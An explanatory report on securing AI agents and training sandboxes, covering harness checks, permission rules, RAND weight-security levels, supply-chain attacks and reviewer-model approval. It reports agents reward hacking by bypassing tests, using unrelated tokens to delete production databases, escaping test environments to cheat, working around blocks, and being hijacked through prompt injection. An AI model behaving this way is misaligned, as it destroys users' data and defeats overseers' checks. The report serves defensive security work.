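# Running AI agents and AI training environments securely: isolation, access control, monitoring and response

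## What runs on the host, and what can go wrong

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop and can take actions through tools, such as a command line or a web browser. Unlike a chatbot, which returns text for a person to read, an agent opens files, installs software, runs programs and contacts other computers, often for a long time before anyone checks what it has done. Companies sell agents, mainly to programmers, and also run huge numbers of them inside the systems where they train and test new models. Securing an agent means deciding what it may access, monitoring what it does, and being able to stop it.

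*Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, defines an agent system as at least one generative model together with scaffolding, the software that gives the model its tools. Many developers call this software the harness. It passes instructions to the model, carries out the model's requests and returns the results. The commands the model requests run on a host, which may be a physical or virtual computer. The model itself usually runs elsewhere, on its provider's servers, and can act on the host only by producing output that the harness interprets.

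### One tool call from start to finish

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent on a laptop to fix a failing test (a test is a short program that checks whether other code behaves as it should). *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes what happens next in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for the terminal. The harness first builds a prompt containing the developer's request, definitions of the available tools, the current folder, and a description of the agent's permissions (which folders it may write to, whether it has network access, and when it should ask first). The harness then sends the prompt to the model, which returns either a closing message or a tool call, a request for one action such as running the test and reporting the output.

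So far nothing has happened on the laptop. Simon Willison, a developer who writes about these systems, illustrates the next step with a toy weather lookup. The harness finds the request in the model's text, runs the matching function and pastes the answer into the next prompt. The earliest restriction is therefore the list of tools, because the harness cannot run a tool it does not have. This restriction is weak for coding agents because their most powerful tools run arbitrary commands, and once an agent has one of those, the rest of the list hardly matters. The passage on permissions is even weaker if nothing enforces it, because it is then only text in the prompt.

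The harness can check a command before running it, when there is nothing yet to undo. Anthropic lets users of its coding agent, Claude Code, attach a script that runs at this point and can block the call or change it. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, the script reads the full command and blocks it because it would force the deletion of a whole folder. The harness then drops the call and tells the model why. If the script finds nothing wrong, it outputs nothing, and the call must still pass the ordinary permission step, where either a person clicks "approve" or a second model judges the command. Anthropic made the second model the default on most subscription plans in August 2026 (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026).

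The command then runs on the host with the rights of a user account, which on a laptop is normally the developer's own. It can read the developer's files and use the developer's credentials (the passwords, keys and tokens that prove a right of access). Under the principle of least privilege, the agent would have only the access its present task needs, which is very little for repairing one test. At this step, a sandbox separates the agent's commands from the rest of the host and the network, and egress control limits which outside addresses the machine may contact and how much data may leave it. Either may cover less than a user assumes. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox applies only to the built-in command tool, so tools that the user connects from other suppliers have to enforce their own limits, and two calls in the same session can run under quite different restrictions.

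A running command can still be stopped, but its effects can't always be undone. For example, killing a process does not retrieve a file that has already left the machine. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a service that Amazon built to run agents' commands during training. When a command exceeds its time limit, the service kills it and the other processes in its group. The service never sends the same command twice, because the first attempt may already have done part of its work.

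Last, the harness appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. Bolin says one user request can lead to hundreds of such rounds. This step is a security risk because the output may include text that a stranger wrote, which is now in the same prompt as the developer's instructions. The output can also be checked at this point. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes a scan that looks for attempts to redirect the agent in tool results and adds a warning before the model reads them.

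Anthropic's harness can write a structured record of each prompt, model request, error and tool result. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an association of large AI developers, calls the harness a "natural control point" for logging and enforcement, since the agent's actions pass through it. But the harness may record a command that launches a script as a single line, and only controls on the host or outside it can detect what the script then does to the disk or the network. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, therefore places controls at several points: filters on what the agent reads, a check of its plan against fixed constraints, permission gates and sandboxes around its actions, and tamper-evident logs at every stage.

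### The same loop in training and evaluation

A training environment consists of a task, its tools and an automatic scorer, and a model practises in it and earns rewards during reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) divides the process into three stages. During a rollout, the current model works on the task in a sandbox, where it reads files and runs commands. The training system then scores the attempt, for instance by the share of tests that pass. Finally, it updates the model's parameters to make rewarded behaviour more likely. An evaluation environment works in almost the same way, but its scores are used only to measure what the model can do. Training and evaluation often share infrastructure. For example, the sandbox service in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) supports training, evaluation and synthetic data generation through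 one interface.

In Amazon's version of the failing-test job, the agent receives a description of a bug and a copy of the code, and works in its own sandbox until it stops. The trainer extracts the agent's changes, applies them to a fresh copy in a second sandbox, restores the official tests and runs them there. The two sandboxes are separate because, as Yan and colleagues report, an earlier agent used a test-configuration file to bypass the tests. The trainer now also leaves such files out of what it copies across. Earning a task's reward by a route its designers did not intend is called reward hacking. A developer running the agent on a laptop might notice the trick and reject the change, but in training the scorer rewards it, and the update makes the agent more likely to do it again.

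There are too many sandboxes for people to watch one by one. Amazon's service created 3.1 million for 122 training runs in two weeks, with up to 11,858 alive at once. One unit of DeepSeek's platform handles about 3 million a day and has peaked near 380,000 at once, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) says that training that model demands millions of concurrent sandboxes. The same report lists containing misbehaviour by more capable agents among the main bottlenecks at that scale, along with issues such as computing density. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the platform keeps an ordered log of every command and its result for each sandbox, but at this scale the logs are useful only if a program reads them.

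Packing many sandboxes onto one machine increases the damage a single agent can do. Operators do it because a sandbox is idle most of the time while the model generates the next action (74 to 91 per cent of the time in the Amazon runs that Yan and colleagues sampled). DeepSeek fits up to 3,200 containers, a light kind of sandbox that shares the host's operating-system kernel, on a single node. Huang and colleagues describe an agent that ran an ordinary text search across the whole file system, hit a kernel bug and crashed the kernel. On a shared machine, such a crash would also take down the other containers.

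The sandboxes also share services, most importantly the package mirror, an internal server from which sandboxed machines fetch software instead of contacting the public internet. In its August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI describes the research environment it had used until that July. Each run had its own container, an internal mirror supplied software, and some workloads could also read web pages through a controlled cache. Many workloads used the same credential for the mirror. A mirror reduces the number of machines that connect to the internet, but it is itself connected to the internet and shared by thousands of sandboxes that are meant to be isolated from each other.

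Blocking all network access changes the results. When Yan and colleagues ran 500 known-correct solutions under different conditions, 15 received differing verdicts, 11 of them when the sandbox had no outbound access. A security setting can cause correct answers to be marked wrong, and a model trained on those marks learns from the errors. So operators tend to allow connections task by task. For example, a DeepSeek training job can allow the main Python package repository but block the JavaScript one.

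A sandbox's actual network access can differ from what its configuration declares. In a live check at Amazon, all six sandboxes labelled as having no outbound access reached the internet, because only a patched version of the software that created sandboxes installed the blocking rules. The service now refuses the label unless it also installs the rules. An unrelated machine on the shared cluster could also run commands inside sandboxes, which in a grading sandbox would have let it alter the reward. Yan and colleagues fixed this by giving each sandbox its own access token, but they had no request logs to show whether anyone had exploited the flaw earlier.

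Evaluation environments may also deliberately omit a product's safeguards. A test of hacking ability, for example, has to run without the filters that block hacking, or it would measure the filters. OpenAI acknowledges that research workloads often run without the safeguards it applies for customers. After the July incident, it built a test of how readily its models compromise infrastructure outside their task. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the product harness and its standing instructions. The same model may therefore be a considerably more dangerous agent in an evaluation environment than in a product, so security there depends mostly on the sandbox and the network.

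### Three sources of harm

An outsider might attack the system itself without misleading the model. In the example of the failing test on the developer's laptop, the project might depend on a software package that an attacker has taken over. When the agent installs the latest version, the attacker's code runs with the developer's rights, just as it would if the developer had typed the same command. NIST excludes ordinary software flaws from its request for information because agents share them with all other programs. Anyone who runs an agent still has to account for them, because the agent may install and execute more unfamiliar software in an afternoon than its user would in a month.

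Harm can also arrive in text the agent reads. For example, the failing test might come with a stranger's bug report that tells AI assistants to send the project's settings file to a certain address. If the agent complies, it has fallen for a prompt injection, which is text planted in material an agent reads that the agent then follows as an instruction. The Frontier Model Forum calls this kind indirect, in contrast to direct injection, where the user types the malicious text. NIST uses "agent hijacking" for indirect injections that make an agent take unintended, harmful actions. These attacks work because tool calls return untrusted data into the same prompt as trusted instructions, with no firm boundary between them. The damage depends on the host. An injected instruction may achieve little in a tight sandbox with few tools, but on a laptop with stored credentials and an open network, it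 can cause the agent to send the settings file to a stranger's server.

The third case needs no attacker. An agent that cannot repair the code may rewrite the test until it passes. If the test needs a database, the agent may find a password in another project's folder and use it to connect to the live database. Anthropic's internal log of such conduct includes an agent that deleted branches of shared code after misreading an instruction, one that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and one that attempted changes to a production database. Anthropic attributes all three to overeagerness, meaning that the agent understood the goal but took more initiative than the user would have approved. It has separate categories for honest mistakes, such as assuming a shared resource is disposable, and for misaligned models, which pursue goals of their own.

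That last distinction is hard to maintain. In March 2026 Anthropic wrote that it did not see misaligned models in practice. In August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) used "misaligned" for agents that had broken out of a test environment to cheat on their assigned tasks, which on Anthropic's list might count as extreme overeagerness. Planted text is also hard to treat as a separate category, because according to the same account some of those agents adopted goals from messages that other agents had left, with no outsider involved. For the host's owner, the motive matters less than where they can apply a control. Authentication and patching keep outsiders away, and filters on incoming text catch some injections, but none of these stops an agent that tries to use a password on its own initiative. A check on the action itself can work in every case, but users often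 want the agent to use a password, so the check has to establish what the user authorised as well as what the command does.

### Who controls which layer

The Frontier Model Forum divides responsibility among model developers, deployers, providers of tools and harnesses, third parties whose services agents contact, and users. On the laptop, the model's developer can train the model to give a stranger's bug report less authority than the user's request, but cannot control which passwords are stored in the next folder. The maker of the harness decides whether a check runs before each command and what gets logged. The deployer, which might be the user's employer, can supply a sandbox, narrow the agent's access and monitor for odd behaviour. A website or package repository may be able to tell how much authority a visiting agent has. The user decides which permissions to grant, and broader permissions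 allow more damage.

The Forum separates these layers by how predictably they behave. Models and harnesses fail in ways that are hard to foresee, whereas limits on files, networks and tools can be deterministic, meaning they hold whatever the model outputs. Setting those limits is mostly the deployer's responsibility. A developer who installs a coding agent on a personal laptop is both user and deployer, and may not know that they have the deployer's responsibilities.

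In training, one company can fill nearly every role, with no user in the ordinary sense. Huang and colleagues use "users" to mean DeepSeek's training and evaluation programs, which request sandboxes on behalf of researchers, and no person is there to answer approval prompts. The roles are instead divided between teams. At Amazon, the training job chooses its own network rules. The template for software-engineering tasks blocks outbound traffic, but a sandbox that another job creates without that template may have no such block.

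## 2023 to 2024: protecting model weights and training clusters from outsiders

In 2023 most AI products still returned text for a person to read, and official security advice was mainly about preventing theft of the model itself. A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. They are stored in files, and anyone who copies the files has the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the US research organisation RAND (2024), explains that a thief avoids the cost of training. It cites estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, whereas running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a piece of a word). A thief also avoids the developer's filters and monitoring, and the developer can't take the copy back. RAND knew of at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time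 had leaked.

### The first official guidance

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, jointly developed the *Guidelines for secure AI system development*. Twenty-three agencies had signed the guidelines when CISA (2023) announced them on 26 November 2023. RAND contributed to the text, as did OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which would be following the advice themselves.

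The guidelines cover design, development, deployment and operation. A developer should first work out who might attack the system and what would happen if a component were compromised or behaved unexpectedly. It should then track its models, data, prompts and logs, and be able to restore a good version after a break-in. The guidelines treat a model from another supplier as untrusted code, to be scanned and opened in a sandbox, because loading a weights file can run code hidden in it. For deployment, the agencies wanted access controls on training pipelines as well as models, and separate environments for sensitive code and data, according to Information Age's *NCSC releases guidelines for secure AI development*. Most of this is ordinary good software practice. A security team would still have to decide how many people may open the weights, or how fast data may leave the system.

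The US National Security Agency wrote *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (NSA, 2024) with the FBI, CISA and agencies from four other countries. It was released on 15 April 2024 for owners of national security systems and for defence contractors that run models someone else built. The guidance advises them to keep weights in an isolated enclave or in a hardware security module, a device that guards secrets such as encryption keys. Privileged access to the weights should require two people. Firewalls should allow only listed connections, models should run inside hardened containers or virtual machines, and operators should assume that an intruder is already in the network or soon will be.

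### RAND's five security levels

RAND's report followed in May 2024. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. They sorted attackers into five grades of capability and defined a security level (SL) to match each grade.

| Level | Attacks it should stop | Some of the measures for weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur and untargeted attacks | Only relevant staff have access, and the system logs it |
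| SL2 | Moderate efforts by professional hackers | Weights stay on servers, never on laptops |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and dishonest employees | Nobody can read the weights directly; each full copy needs several approvers |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits all outgoing data |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Outside production use, weights stay on a completely isolated network |

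SL3's ban on reading weights directly is a large change for researchers, who normally load a model and use it however they like. RAND suggests that they instead use a small set of functions checked by the security team, run any code they want on a server that returns very little data, or work freely in a sealed room with no network. The functions need thorough checking because a program could repeatedly call even one that returns a single weight until it has them all. RAND concedes that much existing software for debugging models and studying their internals breaks the rule because it gives full access to the weights.

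The levels were based on expert judgement, and nobody had tested them against real attackers. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state. RAND considered SL5 unachievable at the time. It also considered only theft, and left out tampering with a model, misuse through its ordinary interface, and most prompt injection.

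### OpenAI's research clusters

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (June 2024) describes how the company applied similar ideas. Its top priority was protecting unreleased weights. Research jobs ran on Microsoft's cloud under Kubernetes, software that assigns jobs to machines, and the network blocked outbound connections except to a short list of destinations. Researchers requested access to stored weights through an internal service. Several people had to approve, and access expired after a set time unless someone renewed it.

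The service also used GPT-4 to suggest the narrowest role that would give a researcher the access they needed to OpenAI's infrastructure. People reviewed the suggestions in case the model had picked the wrong role.

OpenAI allowed exceptions to its rules when research required them, provided other controls compensated. It understandably withheld the details of how it detected intruders, so outsiders can't judge how well the arrangement worked.

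### ShadowRay

Even attackers without a state's resources could get into machines used for AI work. Ray, free software that spreads AI jobs across a cluster, accepts jobs over the network. On servers exposed to the internet, it ran whatever anyone submitted, without requiring a login. *ShadowRay*, an entry in MITRE ATT&CK's public catalogue of attacks, dates the campaign against these servers from September 2023 to March 2024 and lists education, cryptocurrency and biopharma among the sectors hit. VentureBeat reported that the attackers got computing power, passwords, keys and tokens. Oligo, the security company that uncovered the campaign, found that many machines also kept a history of past commands. An intruder could read these commands to learn what the machine was for, and perhaps find secrets typed into them.

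Some machines stayed compromised for at least seven months. Ray's vendor maintained that the software was only for strictly controlled networks, and so disputed that the missing login was a flaw. Because of the dispute, there was no patch and the problem did not appear in security scans, so a company could scan its cluster and conclude that it was safe. Ray's design relied on a network boundary for protection, and many operators had not built one.

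Attacks on Ray clusters continued after the first campaign became public. In November 2025, Oligo reported a second campaign, in which attackers used the clusters to mine cryptocurrency. Cyber Security News put the number of exposed Ray servers by then at more than 230,000, up from thousands.

### Approval by two people

If one employee can open the weights alone, a thief needs only that employee's account or cooperation. Two-person approval is meant to remove this single point of failure. RAND's version requires several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security, to approve every new full copy of the weights, and each approval covers a fixed number of copies. At least two people must also approve changes to the code that guards the weights. RAND warns against bypasses such as a "force submit" option, which makes the second approval optional. At SL4, it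 adds a wait of about 24 hours before a change takes effect, because someone who controlled two employees' laptops could otherwise propose and approve a change overnight.

OpenAI required approval earlier, when a researcher applied for access. This is much easier to work with but protects less, because an intruder who takes over the account before the permission expires gets the same access, as does any program running under the account.

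RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have any access to model weights. Some insisted on the low tens, while others called that unnecessary or unworkable. RAND settled on 20 people who could copy the weights, 50 who could work with them in a sealed room, and 100 who could run code on a server with limited output.

Requiring two people to approve an action suits rare requests that they can examine properly, such as copying a model to a new data centre, but they can't examine every file that a training job reads.

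### A cap on outgoing data

Model weights are large, so capping outbound bandwidth can slow their theft. Copying out one terabyte takes about 22 hours at 100 megabits per second, but about 93 days at 1 megabit per second. A cap only delays the theft, which gives the security team more time to notice it if they are monitoring the traffic.

RAND's limits are far tighter. At SL3, the server on which researchers run their own code should release less data per year than 1 per cent of the size of the weights. For a one-terabyte model, that is 10 gigabytes a year, or roughly 2.5 kilobits a second. The SL4 limit is 5 per cent, but it covers all connections combined, and hardware enforces it.

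| What leaves | At 100 megabits a second | At 1 megabit a second | At 1 per cent of a terabyte per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full weights, 1 terabyte | 22 hours | 93 days | 100 years |
| Compressed copy, 250 gigabytes | 5.6 hours | 23 days | 25 years |
| A 4-kilobyte file of keys | Under a second | Under a second | 13 seconds |

Not all of RAND's worked examples stay within its own limit. It suggests 400 kilobytes an hour and calls this about 100 bits a second, but the rate is about 111 bytes, or nearly 900 bits, a second. It also suggests a monthly quota of one gigabyte for each of up to 50 accounts. That is small for one account, but if all 50 used their quota, 600 gigabytes would leave in a year, or 60 per cent of a one-terabyte model.

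Compression is the most obvious way for a cap to fail. Developers often store each weight in 16 bits, but a model can still perform decently with 4, so a thief needs only a quarter of the data. RAND adds that in some designs, where different parts of the model handle different inputs, a quarter of the weights might be enough for dangerous capabilities. Together, these two reductions leave about 63 gigabytes, which would take less than six days to transfer at 1 megabit a second. RAND therefore advises defenders to assume that the weights are effectively at least ten times smaller than they look.

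A cap on outgoing data also has to cover every route out. Ten connections limited to 1 megabit a second each can together send out a terabyte in just over nine days, and a forgotten copy of the weights on a less protected server may have no limit. Caps are harder to apply to a model in commercial use, which has to send answers to customers all day. RAND's experts argued heatedly over this. Some thought rate limits were extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they were both ineffective and seriously disruptive.

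A cap does little to protect small secrets, as the last row of the table shows. The passwords taken in ShadowRay would have passed under any of these limits, and the attackers used the stolen computing power on the victims' own machines, which a cap does not prevent. A later RAND report covers algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind a model. These are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories, and RAND considers them far harder to contain than weights.

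### Weight security in 2025 and 2026

Both controls were in use at Anthropic by May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter set of protections called ASL-3. These protections included more than 100 security controls, among them two-party authorisation for access to weights and what the company called "preliminary" limits on outgoing bandwidth. Unusual traffic could trigger a block. Anthropic expected the limits to eventually become low enough that a thief would struggle to get the weights out before someone noticed, which implies they were not yet that low. Imposing them had already forced the company to find out what data was leaving its systems, which helped it detect intruders.

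Anthropic's full ASL-3 report specifies protection against non-state attackers. This is roughly RAND's SL3, well below what RAND thought necessary against a capable intelligence service. Laboratories do not publicly state which level they meet. *Security*, a talk that the research organisation FAR.AI published after RAND's report, says developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops, which would fail SL2.

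*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (May 2026) gives a first set of requirements for AI data centres to meet RAND's highest security level. OpenAI's 2024 post had promised that access to sensitive resources would expire. In August 2026, this time in response to its own agents, the company was removing potentially vulnerable shared services from its research environments and cutting back standing privileges (access that people or programs hold permanently), according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

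### The workload inside the wall

The guidance of 2023 and 2024 covered threats inside the network too. RAND treated dishonest employees as one of the main dangers, and NSA told operators to assume a breach. But the adversary was always a person, or software acting for one, and the training job or the model running on the cluster was treated as something to protect.

A few passages addressed risks from the AI itself. The UK and US guidelines asked developers to restrict what an AI component could do if it was able to change files or send output to other systems. The NSA mentioned risks "to and from the AI system". OpenAI used gVisor, software that puts an extra layer between a container and the host's kernel, but only for "some higher-risk tasks". Giving priority to outside threats was reasonable for models that mostly wrote text.

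The emergency measure in NSA's guidance most clearly reflects the assumption that threats come from outside. In a major incident, an operator should be able to disconnect all inbound connections to the AI system. This would block an outside attacker, but an agent already running on the host with valid credentials could still make outbound connections. By August 2026, according to SecurityWeek, OpenAI required stronger sandboxes for any workload that executes untrusted code, including code written by its own models.

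## 2025 to early 2026: coding agents get a command line, and someone must approve each action

In February 2025 Anthropic released Claude Code, which developers start from the terminal, a window for typing commands. According to Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*, it could edit files, run tests and push code to GitHub, where many programmers keep their projects, while "keeping you in the loop at every step". OpenAI's Codex and Cursor's agent came to work much the same way.

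Developers ran these agents on their own machines and under their own accounts because the code, tools and passwords were already there. Gomes and McPeak point out in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that local agents often also have access to production systems, the live systems that customers use. The first main control on these agents was a list of rules, and a person decided whatever the rules left open.

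### A permission file, rule by rule

By default, Claude Code reads project files without asking. It asks before it edits a file or runs a shell command, apart from a built-in set of read-only commands. Users can change this with three kinds of rule, described in Anthropic's *Configure permissions*. An allow rule lets a matching action run without a prompt, an ask rule produces a prompt, and a deny rule blocks the action. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and stops at the first match. A user who denies every command for Amazon's cloud therefore can't use an allow rule to exempt a harmless command that lists files.

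A sample file in Anthropic's settings documentation has three allow rules and four deny rules. (npm is a standard tool for installing and running JavaScript software.)

| Rule | What it does | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Allow `npm run lint` | Runs the project's style checker without a prompt | The project's own files define what "lint" runs, so editing them changes what the rule permits |
| Allow `npm run test *` | Runs the tests, with any options, without a prompt | Tests are programs and can do whatever the developer's account can |
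| Allow reading `~/.zshrc` | Opens the developer's terminal start-up file | Some developers keep keys in this file |
| Deny `curl *` | Blocks a common program for sending and fetching data | Other programs can make the same connection |
| Deny reading `.env` and `.env.*` (two rules) | Blocks the files that usually hold a project's passwords | A script can open the file itself, and other projects have their own `.env` files |
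| Deny reading `secrets/**` | Blocks everything in a folder of that name | Secrets may be in other folders |

Most of these gaps exist because the harness compares a rule with the text of a command, which doesn't show everything the command will do. Anthropic warns that a deny rule on a command "isn't a security boundary around the program". Claude Code splits joined commands and checks each part, so permission for one command doesn't extend to another appended to it. But if the user in the failing-test job has approved file edits for the session, the agent can write a new test and run it without a prompt, and the test can open the `.env` file that the agent's own reading tool can't. Preventing this requires a limit enforced by the operating system, which a sandbox can provide.

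A command that matches no rule, such as one that pushes code to GitHub, normally brings up a prompt that shows the command with a short description. The user can answer yes, no, or yes and don't ask again. For a shell command, the last answer saves a permanent allow rule for the project. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that "always allow" choices silently widen what an agent may do.

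### Three failures on developers' machines

On 26 August 2025 an attacker published malicious versions of Nx, a set of programming tools with about six million installs a week. The attacker had stolen the token that Nx's maintainers used for publishing, and nobody had to approve a release made with it. The malicious versions lacked the signature that shows where a package was built, but the npm registry lets people install unsigned packages, as Strumpflohner explains in *S1ngularity*. The malicious versions stayed up for four hours.

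On each affected machine, the malware ran with the developer's permissions, collected keys and tokens, and posted them publicly from the developer's own GitHub account. It also looked for installed AI agents and had them search for more files with their approval prompts switched off. The prompts gave no protection because any program running under the developer's account could start the agents without them.

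*s1ngularity's Aftermath*, by the cloud-security company Wiz, counts more than 1,700 users whose secrets leaked. The attacker then used stolen tokens to make over 6,700 private code repositories public. The agents contributed little to the leak. About half of the victims had one installed, and the AI step succeeded in under a quarter of cases. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests, and Gemini's default limit on which folders it could read blocked a similar share of its attempts. Most of the more than 50 large organisations that Wiz contacted had not known about the leak, which often appeared on employees' accounts that their employers' logs did not cover.

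In February 2026 the engineer Alexey Grigorev (alexeyondata) lost a live database while watching his coding agent. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, he says he was using Claude Code to move a website to Amazon's cloud with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure. Claude had advised keeping the new site separate from his existing course platform, but he wanted to save $5 to $10 a month.

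Terraform keeps a record of what it has built, and Grigorev had left that record on his old laptop, so Terraform began to build everything again. He stopped it, told the agent to delete the duplicates, and copied the record over from the old laptop. The agent replaced the current record with the old one without his noticing. It then proposed deleting the duplicates with Terraform's "destroy" command, which seemed logical to him, so he let it run. But the old record listed the live platform, and the command deleted its network, its database with two and a half years of coursework, and the automatic backups. Amazon found a copy that he could not see and restored it 24 hours later. Fortune (2026) traced the loss to the same setup mistake.

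The agent had enough access to delete the whole platform, and Grigorev had neither deletion protection nor backups outside Terraform's control. A person reviewed the destructive command, but the fact he needed was in another file. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) identifies this as a new problem with approving agents' actions, since an action may not contain the information needed to judge it.

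In April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. The agent deleted it with one call, using a token it had found in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS's founder, whom The Daily WTF quotes, had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know it could also delete databases. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage.

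Railway, the company that hosted the database, gives its account in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The token had the widest access Railway offers. Railway's website gave customers 48 hours to undo such a deletion, but its API deleted immediately. The founder said the backups had gone too, whereas Railway says they only looked unavailable and it recovered all the data. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API. A rule against `curl`, like the one in Anthropic's sample, would have matched the agent's command but not the same request sent from a script.

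### Why people approve nearly everything

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users accepted 93 per cent of permission prompts, and in August it reported 97 per cent. A high approval rate alone is weak evidence of carelessness, since most of the commands are harmless. A better test is to plant a dangerous command and see which users reject it.

Anthropic tested whether people would reject a dangerous command, using 1,053 paid testers who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through a coding session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Developers guarding their own databases might do better, since the testers were working in a test environment and had nothing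 of their own at risk. Anthropic also had a product to promote as an alternative to manual approval. Neither caveat seems enough to explain such a high failure rate.

The drop from 17 to 5 per cent fits approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention as prompts accumulate. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a reviewer who gets five requests a day with one who gets five hundred and, by the three-hundredth harmless request, is tired and used to clicking "approve". The paper argues that an agent's designer can draw on only a limited amount of human attention. An attacker could also deliberately exhaust it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers or show them harmless-looking summaries.

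Fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session. The prompts are often hard to judge. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security*, most show a raw command on one line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105. In 80, the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports had both problems). One example of an uninformative prompt is a request to run a Python set-up script. The command is short and looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains.

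Small error rates add up over a long session. If a reviewer misses one dangerous request in ten, far better than the testers did, the chance that at least one of ten such requests passes is about 65 per cent (1 − 0.9¹⁰). At the testers' actual rate, the chance that at least one passes is 98 per cent after only two dangerous requests. Both figures assume that each miss is independent of the others. If the reviewer always misses one particular kind of request and the agent repeats it, every repetition passes.

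Many users avoid the interruptions by turning off some or all of the approval prompts. By June 2026, 62 per cent of Claude Code users had either bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts bypassed. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its own staff allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets the agent do almost anything a program can. One settings file let Codex start another copy of itself with its limits switched off.

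Some of this may be a sensible change of method. According to The Decoder's report on an Anthropic study of Claude Code, new users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent in about 9 per cent of work steps, compared with 5 per cent for new users. Watching the work and stepping in can be a better use of attention than approving each command, but only if the person recognises the problem in time, which Grigorev did not do even though he was watching.

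### A second model reviews the action

In spring 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both released an option in which a second model, instead of the user, answers most of the approval prompts. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of permission systems, found that constant prompts are often the only other option in commercial agents, and that users may have little or no control over the reviewing model.

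Anthropic's auto mode normally sends shell commands, web requests and edits outside the project folder to the reviewer. File reads skip review, and so do edits inside the project folder, because developers can usually inspect and reverse those edits through version control. Auto mode also suspends allow rules that would permit arbitrary code, such as a blanket rule for Python, because they would let the most dangerous commands bypass the reviewer.

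The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer to approve an action. It also removes the results of earlier tool calls, where planted instructions would appear. If a file tells the agent to send the project's passwords to a website, the reviewer never reads the file, but it can see that the user didn't ask the agent to send them anywhere. With this text removed, the reviewer can't always tell where a detail came from. In one incident, a user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent chose the job with the closest name and tried to delete it. Auto mode would block this because the job might belong to someone else.

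Review has two stages. First, a quick filter gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. If the filter flags an action, the same model reasons about it before deciding whether to block it. On 10,000 real tool calls from Anthropic staff, the filter alone wrongly blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless actions. Adding the second stage cut this to 0.4 per cent, but it also raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6 to 17 per cent on a set of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions.

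In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised that the action was dangerous but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. It might, for example, take "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to shared code) as permission to overwrite the project's history. Removing the user's messages reduced the misses further, but then the reviewer blocked actions users had plainly requested.

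*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's use of a separate Codex agent to review only those actions that require going outside the sandbox. The reviewer considers what the user wanted, the context, the security policy and the likely effect. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7, and a person had to step in for 3.

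A refusal doesn't usually end the job. Both systems return the reason to the agent, which then looks for a safer way to continue. Anthropic also tells the agent not to work around the block, but that instruction is only text in the prompt. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that this search can feel like overreach when the user objected to the aim and not just to one command. Both companies therefore limit repeated attempts. Auto mode hands control to the user after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session, and ends the run if no user is present.

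| Reviewer | Test | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | 52 real cases of overeager agents | 17% |
| Auto mode | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| Auto mode | 1,053 planted commands | 11% |
| Human testers | The same 1,053 commands | 86.4% |
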